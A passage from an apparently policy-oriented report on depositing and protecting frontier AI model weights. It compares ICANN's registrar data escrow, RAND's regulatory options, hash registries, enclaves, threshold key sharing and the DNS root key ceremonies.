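A reward could persuade some companies to take part that would not otherwise volunteer. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes protecting developers from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of models if the developers meet the standards of a private, government-authorised body. Developers could choose among several competing bodies, and Ball includes safeguards against their shopping for the most lenient one. Because the protection concerns misuse by customers, a certified developer would presumably still be liable for carelessness that led to a theft.

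### RegisterFly

The best record of compulsory deposit comes from internet domain names. Companies called registrars sell names such as example.com and keep the records of who owns them. Registrars work under contracts with the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), the non-profit that coordinates the domain name system. In 2007 one registrar, RegisterFly, collapsed during a fight between its owners.

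ICANN's *Registerfly and Registrars* (2007) estimated that the registrar RegisterFly had at least 100,000 customers and about a million domain names. RegisterFly failed to renew names that were due to expire, and customers reported losing hundreds of them, possibly thousands. Many customers also could not move their names to another registrar. ICANN could not simply transfer the customers to a competitor, because RegisterFly held the records that showed who they were.

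ICANN's contracts already required registrars to deposit these records. But according to Levine, in *Registerfly Victims Are Really Stuck Now*, ICANN had never set up the escrow. It had to rely on its contractual right to inspect and copy the data. ICANN's *RegisterFly Update* (2007) reports that ICANN demanded access on 21 February and sent two employees to the company's New Jersey offices six days later, but RegisterFly refused to let them in. RegisterFly supplied part of the data on 5 March. ICANN went to court and on 9 May, 11 weeks after the first demand, won a contempt order because RegisterFly still had not produced complete records. At the end of May the registrar GoDaddy agreed to take over the names under a deal that, according to ICANN (2007), also covered the data behind RegisterFly's privacy service.

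A right of access was thus of little use against a collapsing company that would not cooperate. A step that required none of RegisterFly's data helped sooner. In early March, the registries, which run the master lists for endings such as .com and .org, agreed to stop the deletion of RegisterFly names that had already expired.

The case also shows how a register can go wrong. ICANN had approved a company called Top Class Names as a registrar, not RegisterFly. Top Class Names changed its name to RegisterFly within a couple of months and later told ICANN that it had new management. A register of AI developers would need to record changes of ownership, and someone would have to review them.

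### How the deposits work

ICANN started the escrow programme in November 2007 with the storage company Iron Mountain as its agent. Under ICANN's *Registrar Data Escrow Specifications 2024*, every registrar deposits its full records weekly, and large registrars also send daily updates. A newer edition with updated data and encryption rules has since replaced it.

The registrar puts the records into plain tables and computes a hash of each file. It then compresses the files, encrypts them with the agent's public key, signs them with its own private key and uploads them. The agent decrypts the files and checks the signature, the hashes and the format of every record. One faulty record makes the whole deposit fail. The agent has 24 hours to tell ICANN whether a deposit was valid, faulty or missing. In the procedure ICANN tested in 2008, the agent then destroyed the readable copy and stored the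 encrypted one.

The encryption protects the records from outsiders but not from the agent, which needs the decryption key to check them. An intruder who stole that key and the stored files could read every deposit.

ICANN rehearsed the release of data before relying on it. It deposited records from its own registrar account, demanded them back and confirmed that the returned files were identical. The rehearsals revealed an offline fax machine and a mistyped email setting, small faults that could have delayed a real release. ICANN also strengthened the defence against forged demands by requiring the agent to telephone both the person who wrote the demand and a second ICANN officer or lawyer, using the switchboard number on ICANN's website.

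The 2008 procedure gave the agent five business days to release the data. The 2024 edition allows 24 hours after an email signed with ICANN's private key. It does not mention the telephone calls, although a separate contract could still require them. Without the calls, a thief who had ICANN's signing key could forge a demand. The thief would also need ICANN's decryption key to read the data, because the agent encrypts it for ICANN before sending it.

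Registrars keep some choice of agent. ICANN's *Accredited Registrars* lists one agent that registrars can use free of charge, the German company DENIC Services, and four that they can pay to use. A registrar can change agents with seven days' notice, but may not use one that shares owners, managers or staff with it. ICANN can inspect any agent's records and systems.

In practice, the subsidy leaves registrars little of this choice. By early 2008, nearly 750 of the 900 registrars had chosen ICANN's free agent and two had chosen another. When DENIC took over the free service in 2024, it expected about 2,500 registrars and 219 million names. The previous agent's contract was worth $800,000 a year, according to the trade publication Domain Incite, or less than half a cent per name if it covered a similar number. Domain Incite also reports that in 2015 about 20 European registrars told ICANN that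 a court ruling on privacy had made it illegal for them to keep using its American agent. They could have switched to a European agent, but wanted ICANN to pay for it. Because leaving cost money, their main way of influencing the free agent was to complain to ICANN.

### What the compulsory deposits have achieved

Compulsion, combined with a free service, produced nearly complete coverage. By May 2013 the enrolled registrars managed 99.9% of the names under generic endings such as .com, according to ICANN's *De-Accredited Registrar Transition Procedure* (2013). By then ICANN had used its procedure dozens of times to move customers away from failed registrars. A failing registrar that cooperates can usually transfer the names itself. Otherwise, the escrowed records can supply the kind of data that ICANN had to sue RegisterFly to get. After the registrar AlpNames collapsed, internetnews.me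 reported that the companies taking over its names would use escrowed data to rebuild customers' contact details.

Most registrars appear to comply without much pressure. ICANN's *2025 Registrar Complaints per Compliance Approach & Process* counts 1,779 complaints about registrars' escrow deposits in 2025, of which ICANN closed 1,519 before sending a first notice. In this category, it sent 280 first notices, 47 second notices and one formal notice of breach. ICANN's *2025 Enforcement Reasons for Registrars and Registries* lists missing deposits among the reasons for breach notices to four registrars. The numbers probably differ because some cases began with another problem, most often unpaid fees. Neither count covers thefts from escrow agents.

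A deposit can also be nearly useless even when it arrives on time. Many owners register names through a proxy service, whose details then appear in place of their own. When the registrar Pheenix disappeared, another registrar, EnCirca, took over up to 6,000 of its names and warned that it might never be able to return many of them to their owners. Domain Incite quotes EnCirca's complaint that the escrowed data was "often devoid of any identifying ownership information". In 2008 ICANN only encouraged registrars to deposit the details of proxy customers. The 2024 edition of its rules requires this, but only for proxy services that the registrar or an affiliate offers. Automatic checks can confirm that the owner field is filled in, but not that it names the actual owner.

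### Why domain records suit escrow better than weights do

A domain name's owner can't switch to an equivalent, because there is only one example.com. If the ownership record disappears, the owner may lose a business address for good. An AI model's customers can usually switch to another model, though some will have to rebuild products that depended on the old one.

Domain records are also easy to use after a release, because another registrar can load the tables into its own system and contact the customers. But anyone taking over a large AI model needs suitable processors and engineers who can run it, so a deposit of weights alone may not restore the service.

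The largest difference is in what a thief gets. In 2008 much of the deposited material was contact information that anyone could look up in the public Whois directory. Registrars now hide more of it, and a leak could help criminals deceive people. But an owner's telephone number does not give a thief control of the domain name, whereas someone who steals weights has the model itself.

ICANN can therefore safely require many copies, but requiring as many copies of model weights would be reckless. The agents that registrars pay for themselves must keep two copies of every deposit for a year. With a full deposit each week, that comes to about 104 copies of a registrar's records at any time.

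### Which aims require a copy of the weights?

Compulsion reaches every operator, including careless ones. That supports a legal duty of some kind, but not necessarily a deposit rule, because a custody rule can also cover every operator.

The best reason for a deposit is that the model can survive if its developer fails. A developer is least likely to meet a duty to keep its weights when it has run out of money and its staff are leaving. The RegisterFly case also showed that a right of access can be slow to enforce against such a company. Because the weights are likely to be among a failed developer's most valuable assets, its creditors have a reason to preserve them, but also to sell them to the highest bidder. Meanwhile, copies may sit on poorly guarded rented servers.

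A law could deal with this by requiring a deposit only when a developer shows signs of failing, such as missed payments or a bankruptcy filing. The depositary would then take over the weights and confirm that the company had deleted its own copies, so it would not have to hold a second copy for years while the company was healthy. But the order could come too late. ICANN met RegisterFly's managers about the company's failings in June 2006, eight months before ICANN demanded the data. A standing deposit might be worth the small risk for models that pose little danger and matter to many customers, but the government might prefer that nobody keep a copy of the most dangerous ones.

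To preserve evidence after an accident or a crime, the law would mostly need to require developers to keep each version of their models. Investigators need the exact version that was in use, and Ball notes that developers now adjust their models' weights almost weekly. Storing a year of weekly versions of the 805-gigabyte DeepSeek model would take about 42 terabytes, a trivial cost for a large developer. Under escrow, the developer would have to deliver a new version every week. If the developer instead kept the versions itself and registered a fingerprint of each one at release, investigators could tell whether it later gave them a different file.

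A fingerprint cannot restore a file that the developer has deleted, so a deposit still protects better against a company that destroys evidence. Criminal penalties for destroying evidence reduce this advantage without requiring a second copy. A retention duty also creates a security risk, because it stops a developer from deleting a dangerous model. Limiting the duty to a few years and keeping old versions offline would reduce that risk.

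Independent testers can work on the developer's own machines, but a regulator might worry that the developer will show them a safer model than the one its customers use. The testers could compare the files with the registered fingerprint. Requiring a deposit would not prevent this substitution, because a dishonest developer could deposit the safer model too.

To warn the right people after a theft, the government needs only a register of contacts, such as the one the FRONTIER Act would create. But such a register is hard to keep current. Pheenix, for example, stopped answering ICANN. A register updated once a year could be months out of date. Weekly deposits give ICANN an early sign of trouble because the escrow agent reports a missed deposit within a day. A regulator could get the same warning by having each developer send a short signed message every week to confirm its contact details.

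### RAND's four ways to make developers protect weights

Mitch and colleagues compare four ways to improve developers' security. They studied the rules for industries including nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and interviewed 17 people from government, AI companies and cybersecurity. The table gives their ratings.

| Approach | What makes developers take part | Security | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
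|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | Law, with penalties and the power to suspend operations | High | High | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | Loss of government business | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry consortium that certifies members | Reputation | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government support | Market forces | Low | Low | Low |

Under government-enforced standards, a new institute in the Commerce Department would oversee every developer of high-risk models. Developers would register their models and submit security plans, and the institute would inspect the developers and try to break into their systems. Mitch and colleagues conclude that this approach could set the highest standard and has the best chance of stopping foreign states, but would probably cost the industry the most.

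Authorisation for federal use would extend the existing programme that approves cloud services for government agencies. Developers would meet stricter requirements for more sensitive work, and outside assessors would check compliance. It would not affect developers willing to forgo government customers, and strict requirements might lead more developers to make that choice.

A consortium would write its own standards, hire outside auditors and publish a list of certified developers. RAND considers its incentives the weakest of the three formal schemes and expects its requirements to be more lenient, to encourage companies to join. The consortium's advantage is that people who run these systems would write the rules, and companies may follow rules more sincerely if they helped write them.

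Under the last approach, the government would share intelligence and help with standards, staff vetting and test attacks, but could not make developers improve. They would choose their own practices, so security would remain uneven.

Mitch and colleagues advise policymakers to choose an approach according to how dangerous they think AI could become and how far they trust market incentives. They consider strict government rules justified if the harm could be catastrophic. Their ratings of the four approaches are informed judgements, not measurements, because no country has tried all four on AI developers. The ratings suggest that compulsion's main advantages are wide coverage and the power to enforce a high standard. None of the checks that RAND lists for the three formal schemes involves depositing weights, so even under the strictest scheme the developer would keep the only copies.

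RAND also found that such schemes work less well if they lack a capable body in charge, clear security requirements, a way to check compliance, or penalties. Before RegisterFly, ICANN required data deposits but had not built the system to receive and check them. S. 2938 has heavy fines for developers but no security requirement for the depositary.

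## Can a scheme be built so that the central party has little to leak?

A law can limit the damage from a poorly guarded depositary by giving it less to guard. A register of hashes contains almost nothing worth stealing, and a thief who takes an encrypted copy of a model cannot run it without the key. Engineers already know how to build hash registers and encrypted storage, but protecting a model while it runs is much harder.

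### Registering a fingerprint

In a fingerprint registry, the operator files the hash of its model and the registry records the date. An inspector reading 2 gigabytes a second would need about seven minutes to check the 805-gigabyte DeepSeek model against its entry. A match shows that the file is identical to the one the operator registered and that it existed by the recorded date.

*GROVE* (Waheed, Duddu and Asokan, 2024) uses such a registry to settle disputes over copied models. Owners register a hash of each model before deploying it. If one owner accuses another of copying, a trusted verifier checks both models against their registered hashes and rejects the claim unless the accuser registered first. This gives owners a reason to register even without the threat of a fine, because an owner who registers late may be unable to prove that a rival's model is the copy. Insurers might also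 require registration before covering model theft.

In the simplest version of this procedure, the owners send the verifier their complete models, so during a dispute the verifier briefly holds a second copy of each, which the registry otherwise avoids. Waheed and colleagues mention cryptographic proofs and protected hardware as alternatives but do not develop them.

Changing even one weight gives the file a new hash, which helps a thief but also burdens honest operators. For example, rounding a model's weights to save memory changes the hash, so an operator would have to register every version it uses.

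A verifier can recognise an altered copy of a model by comparing its behaviour with the original's. Waheed and colleagues tested this on small models that classify items in a network, such as scientific papers linked by citations. The verifier runs both models on the same data and compares the list of numbers that each computes for every item. About 90% of the lists were similar when one model was trained to imitate the other, against about 10% when the models were trained independently. The method caught every copy disguised by fine-tuning. The basic version failed for most datasets when 30% to 40% of the copy's weights were set to zero. A strengthened version worked with up to 40% set to zero, beyond which the copy lost more than five percentage points of accuracy.

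These results may not carry over to large language models, which are much bigger. The strengthened version also wrongly flagged 1.4% of independent models on the worst of the six datasets. At that rate, comparing a suspect model with 1,000 registered ones would produce about 14 false matches. A regulator could use such a test to decide what to investigate, but not to prove theft.

A registry also can't reveal a model that its developer never registered. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a way to look for hidden training runs by accounting for chip use. A data centre records what its chips do, and inspectors check whether the unexplained time is enough for a forbidden run. If 10,000 chips provide 240,000 chip-hours a day and verified work accounts for 235,000, at most 5,000 a day are left for secret work. Verifying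 the records is difficult. Inspectors may need to repeat some of the work in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak, which again puts sensitive material at a second site.

### Testing the model without taking it away

An inspector can visit the operator and test the model there. The SL5 draft from Thiergart and colleagues would suit such visits, although they wrote it for developers' own security. It keeps the weights in isolated networks that run only authorised software, each inside a single building. Systems outside send the model questions across a guarded boundary. An inspector could send questions the same way, and the developer could do any fine-tuning inside.

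The inspector would still have to trust the operator's machines, which could display the registered hash while running a safer model. This deception is harder if the inspector watches the staff load the file, or if both sides have checked the hashing program. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often substitute for verification technology that is not ready, and they expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective too.

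Protected hardware could reduce how much each side has to trust the other. An enclave, or trusted execution environment, is a protected area of a processor that hides a program and its data from the other software on the machine. An evaluation could work like this:

1. The operator and the inspector agree on a test program and check its code.
2. The enclave starts the program and signs a statement containing the program's hash.
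3. Both sides check the statement. The operator then sends the encrypted weights, and the inspector sends encrypted test questions.
4. The program decrypts both, computes the hash of the weights and runs the tests.
5. It releases a signed report containing the hash and the scores, then erases everything else.

The inspector learns how the model with that fingerprint performed without seeing the weights. The operator never sees the questions, which matters if the tests are classified. The inspector can also have the operator's service produce a similar signed statement to confirm that customers get the same model.

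The weak point is physical access. Jain and colleagues warn that someone who can reach the machine may recover readable weights by probing its memory or bypassing its firmware, even if the processor has these protections. Keeping the enclave in an agency's building would give a spy on the agency's staff that access, while keeping it in the operator's building would let a dishonest operator tamper with the machine and forge a good result. A site guarded by both sides would be safer than either, but more expensive.

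The signed statements also depend on a private key inside the chip, and anyone who extracts it can forge them. Scher and Thiergart warn of the same risk for chips that report their location. According to Gekker and colleagues, the chip's manufacturer normally manages the keys in such systems. With an enclave, the agency doesn't have to hold weights, but the manufacturer becomes another central party whose keys are worth stealing.

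Some of this hardware is already on sale. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes Nvidia's H100 as the first graphics processor with confidential computing, the industry's term for running programs in enclaves. Gekker and colleagues report that Microsoft is working with OpenAI, and Amazon with Anthropic, to use confidential computing for models that serve customers. These projects aim to protect weights on a cloud company's machines, so adapting them for government tests would take further work. Gekker and colleagues also find a substantial gap between demonstrations and production systems, and no common standard for checking enclaves from different manufacturers.

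An enclave suits a fixed list of questions better than open-ended probing, because skilled testers change their approach as they learn about a model, and the operator would have to approve each new program. Scher and Thiergart add that the science of evaluating AI is still at an early stage, so even a perfectly secure test may miss a dangerous ability.

### Depositing an encrypted copy

If the law requires a deposit, the depositary can store the file encrypted while someone else keeps the key. A thief then has to break into both. As in the earlier example of a secret split into two pieces, this greatly reduces the risk of theft if the two breaches are independent.

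The deposit's usefulness depends on who has the key. If only the operator has it, the deposit adds almost no risk of theft, but nobody can open it after the operator collapses or refuses to cooperate. If a court or a second agency has the key, the deposit stays usable, but the government could also open it against the operator's wishes.

A thief who steals the encrypted file can keep it and wait for the key to leak, perhaps years later. The depositary cannot prevent this by re-encrypting its copy with a new key, because the thief still has the old version. But if the key's holders destroy every copy of the key, all copies of the encrypted file become useless, including stolen ones. A duty to delete is therefore easier to carry out than it would be for unencrypted weights.

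The depositary also cannot tell whether an encrypted deposit contains a model or random numbers. ICANN's escrow agents check each deposit by decrypting it, which exposes its contents. For weights, a secure enclave could decrypt the file, compare its hash with the registered one and report only whether they match.

Encryption can also tie a model to approved hardware, as the Weight Custody Manifest does. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* describes two stricter methods. One uses tiny manufacturing differences between chips to make a model run correctly only on a particular chip, and the other builds the weights permanently into the silicon. Both hinder copying but are poorly suited to escrow, because a model tied to one chip may become useless when that chip fails, and nobody can update a model built into silicon.

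*Tessera* (2026) proposes to decrypt weights only after they enter the processor, so that they are never stored unencrypted in main memory. The design is for small devices outside data centres, where an attacker can often get hold of the machine. In a demonstration, the researchers read all the weights of three small models from the memory of an Nvidia Jetson device without exploiting any flaw. They project that their design could process 22.1 gigabytes a second, about 98% of the memory's maximum speed. Data-centre processors read memory hundreds of times faster, so the projection does not show that the method would work for a leading model.

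### Dividing the key among several holders

Shamir published the standard method of threshold sharing in 1979. The secret is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each holder receives one point on the line. Two points determine the line and therefore the secret, but a single point gives no information about the secret.

Suppose the secret is 9, there are three holders, and any two should be able to rebuild it. To keep the numbers within a fixed range, the arithmetic works like a clock with 17 hours, on which 19 becomes 2. The owner picks a random slope, say 5, and calculates 9 + 5x:

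- Holder 1 gets 9 + 5 = 14.
- Holder 2 gets 9 + 10 = 19, which becomes 2.
- Holder 3 gets 9 + 15 = 24, which becomes 7.

If holders 1 and 2 meet, they see that the line goes from 14 to 2 in one step, a change of −12, or 5 on the 17-hour clock. Going back one step from 14 gives 14 − 5 = 9, the secret. Holder 1 alone knows only 14. The secret could be 9 with a slope of 5, 10 with a slope of 4, or any other number on the clock with a matching slope, and all are equally likely.

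A real scheme does the same with numbers as large as an encryption key. To require three holders instead of two, the owner uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine. Each share is about as large as the secret, so it makes sense for the owner to encrypt the weights once and split only the 32-byte key.

Suppose that each of the three holders has a 0.05 chance of a breach in a year, independently of the others. A thief gets the key by breaching any two of them or all three, which has a probability of

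3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.007125 + 0.000125 = 0.00725.

That is about a seventh of the risk with one holder. If each holder also has a 0.05 chance of losing its share, the probability of losing at least two shares, which makes the key unrecoverable, is again 0.00725. The next table gives the results for other arrangements with the same 5% risks.

| Arrangement | Chance that a thief gets the key | Chance of losing the key |
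|---|---|---|
| One holder | 5% | 5% |
| Any 2 of 3 | 0.73% | 0.73% |
| All 3 of 3 | 0.013% | 14% |
| Any 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| Any 5 of 7 | 0.0006% | 0.38% |

Requiring more of the holders to cooperate makes theft less likely but loss more likely. For deposited weights, a strict threshold such as five of seven would usually be better, because the developer has other copies as long as it stays in business.

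These risks are for a single year, but a thief can collect shares over many years. In ten years, each holder has about a 40% chance of a breach, so a thief has about a 35% chance of getting two of the three shares. That is barely better than giving the whole key to one holder. The holders can reduce this risk by regularly replacing the shares without changing the secret. In the example, they could add 3x to their numbers to get 0, 8 and 16. Any two of the new shares still produce 9, but an old share combined with a new one gives a wrong answer. If the holders do this every year and destroy the old shares, the ten-year risk of theft falls to about 7%.

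The calculation also assumes that the holders fail independently, which they would not if they used the shared software that Green warned about. A 1% yearly chance of a flaw that exposes every share would raise the total risk from 0.73% to about 1.7%. Shared staff, such as a contractor who maintains two holders' computers, cause a similar problem. A government can also order every holder on its territory to hand over its share, perhaps in secret, as Britain did when it demanded access from Apple. Placing holders in several countries would prevent this, but a security agency is unlikely to let a foreign institution help control its access to a model.

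Sharing does not protect the key while the holders are rebuilding it. The machine that combines the shares has the whole key, as the police computer did when it combined the components from Clipper's two escrow agents. An intruder who controls that machine can take the key without stealing shares from any of the holders. The machine that first creates and divides the key is just as sensitive. Staff should keep both machines offline, use them only with several people watching, and wipe them afterwards.

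### How the internet protects its root key

The internet has used a scheme of this kind since 2010. The domain name system translates names such as example.com into the numerical addresses that computers use, and digital signatures let computers detect false answers. Computers check those signatures through a chain of keys that starts with a single root key. IANA, the part of ICANN that runs the top level of the system, manages the root key.

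The company Verisign does the everyday signing with another key. According to CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023), Verisign sends IANA a file of public keys a month or two before each ceremony, and IANA signs them for use in the next quarter. Neither organisation gives the other a private key. IANA needs the root key for this only four times a year, so it can keep the key offline otherwise.

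The DNS root zone's key-signing key (KSK) is kept in hardware security modules at two sites, in California and Virginia. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven "crypto officers" to activate a module. The officers must come from separate organisations unconnected to ICANN, the ICANN subsidiary that operates the key, or Verisign. The other roles in IANA's *KSK Key Management Procedure* include an administrator, people who control the safes, and internal and external witnesses.

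Anyone can watch a ceremony live online, according to IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 59*, and a few people can attend in person. The organisers later post the recordings. The agenda for the ceremony on 12 August 2026 in El Segundo, California, was to sign for the last quarter of the year and destroy two old hardware modules (IANA, *Root KSK Ceremony 62*).

Each site also keeps encrypted backups of the root key. IANA's policy splits the key that decrypts them among seven outsiders, any five of whom can rebuild it. No person or organisation may ever hold the whole decryption key. The outsiders must prove every year that they still have their shares, which is more likely to reveal a missing share than a copied one. If anyone loses track of a backup while a new root key is being sent to the sites, IANA must treat the new key as compromised and never use it.

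The crypto officers are a weaker barrier than one would expect from the numbers. Their cards unlock a module that contains the whole root key, rather than each holding a piece of it. The cards stay in safe deposit boxes at the site, and the policy sets the same PIN, 11223344, for every card. If the officers cannot come in time, IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025) allows staff to drill the boxes open while someone films them. The officers therefore protect the key mainly by making misuse hard to hide. The recovery shares are a stronger barrier because the outsiders hold them and the staff cannot unlock the backups without enough of them.

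The officers came from separate organisations but shared a weakness that the Covid-19 pandemic exposed. They could not travel in 2020, when IANA was preparing to replace the root key, according to a timeline by NOG.FI, a Finnish group of network operators. ICANN recalled in July 2026 that ceremonies had to go ahead with remote attendance only. Equipment can also be a shared weakness. IANA generated a replacement key in 2023 but abandoned it because its hardware module was reaching the end of its supported life. It generated another in 2024, which it keeps in modules from a different manufacturer, Thales, according to ICANN's *Proposal for Root Zone KSK Algorithm Rollover* (2026).

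That key has signed the root since 11 October 2026, according to IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers*. IANA published it 21 months earlier to give the computers that check signatures time to accept it, and more than 95% of those that report their status had accepted it by July. IANA is due to revoke the old key in January 2027. IANA can therefore recover from losing the root key, and under its disaster procedure, staff generate a new one if no backup is available.

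IANA protects a root key that it uses itself, so its scheme is careful custody rather than escrow. A depositary for weights could copy the separate sites, the outside holders of key shares and the public recordings if it opened deposits only a few times a year. But opening a deposit exposes the whole model, while each root ceremony releases only signatures.

### Using a secret while it stays in pieces

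Threshold signing avoids the dangerous step of rebuilding a signing key from its shares. Each holder performs part of the calculation with its own share, and the results combine into one ordinary signature. The holders can also create the key jointly, so that nobody ever has the whole key.

The same small numbers show why this works. With the first two shares, the secret is twice holder 1's number minus holder 2's, so it is 2 × 14 − 2 = 26, or 9 on the 17-hour clock. Suppose the signature requires the secret multiplied by 4. With the whole key, that would be 9 × 4 = 36, or 2 on the clock. Instead, holder 1 can calculate 2 × 14 × 4 = 112, which becomes 10, and holder 2 can calculate −2 × 4 = −8, which becomes 9. These add up to 19, which is also 2 on the clock. In practice, the holders add random numbers so that these partial answers do not reveal their shares.

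This technology is ready for use. The Internet Research Task Force published a specification for one method, called FROST, in 2024, and some companies that store cryptocurrency use similar methods. A law could give the developer and an agency one share each and require both for every signature. A thief who stole only one share could not sign anything. But the agency could block an urgent software update, and the loss of either share would make the key unusable. Giving a third share to a court and requiring any two of the three would solve both problems, but the agency and the court could then sign without the developer, which would bring back the doubt about who made a signature.

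Holders can in principle run a model the same way. If a weight of 7 is split into 3 and 4, and the input is 5, one holder calculates 15, the other calculates 20, and the sum is 35, which is 7 × 5. But some steps in a model give the wrong total when each holder applies them separately. One common step replaces negative numbers with zero. If the holders have −10 and 4, the true total is −6, so the result should be 0. Applying the step separately gives 0 and 4, which add up to 4.

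To get the right answer without revealing their numbers, the holders have to exchange messages at every such step. After the model's first layer, they also have to do so for most multiplications, because the inputs are now in pieces too. Each holder needs enough machines to process a share at least as large as the original model. PUMA, a research system published in 2023, took about five minutes to produce one token (a word or part of one) from a model with 7 billion weights. At that speed, a 200-token answer would take almost 17 hours. Later systems are faster, but leading models are far larger. The DeepSeek model's files are more than 50 times the size of a 7-billion-weight model stored at 16 bits per weight.

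### Secure hardware that could run a model

Gekker and colleagues propose a secure weight module, a device that would protect weights much as a hardware security module protects keys. It would store and run a model inside a tamper-resistant case, accepting questions and returning answers, with no command for exporting the weights. It would have no operating system or other general-purpose software, whereas an enclave depends on dozens of components, any one of which could expose the weights if compromised. The weights would sit in a store that can be loaded only once, connected to the area for questions and answers by fixed pathways designed to keep the weights from leaking.

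Nobody has built such a module. An ordinary hardware security module performs fairly simple calculations, but this one would need, in effect, a complete AI processor. Gekker and colleagues cite estimates from leading firms that tamper resistance against the most capable states would take 18 months to four years to develop, and they expect the full module to be several years away. The experts they consulted ranked the module eighth among priorities for AI security and confidential computing fourth.

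Scher and Thiergart describe a related device that might arrive sooner. A secure processor would sit beside an existing AI chip and control what the chip does, and a case around both could destroy the chip if it detected tampering. In 2024 they thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to chips already in use. The device is meant to verify how people use the chips, so it would not replace a vault for weights.

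A finished secure weight module would let an agency store and test a model without being able to copy its weights. Someone would still control the keys that load and update the module, and Gekker and colleagues want developers and governments to decide early who that should be. The module would not prevent distillation, which needs only the model's answers. Cryptographers spent decades proving that a hardware security module's answers do not reveal its keys, but no comparable proof exists for AI models. An agency could reduce this risk by strictly limiting the number of questions, which a company with millions of customers cannot do.
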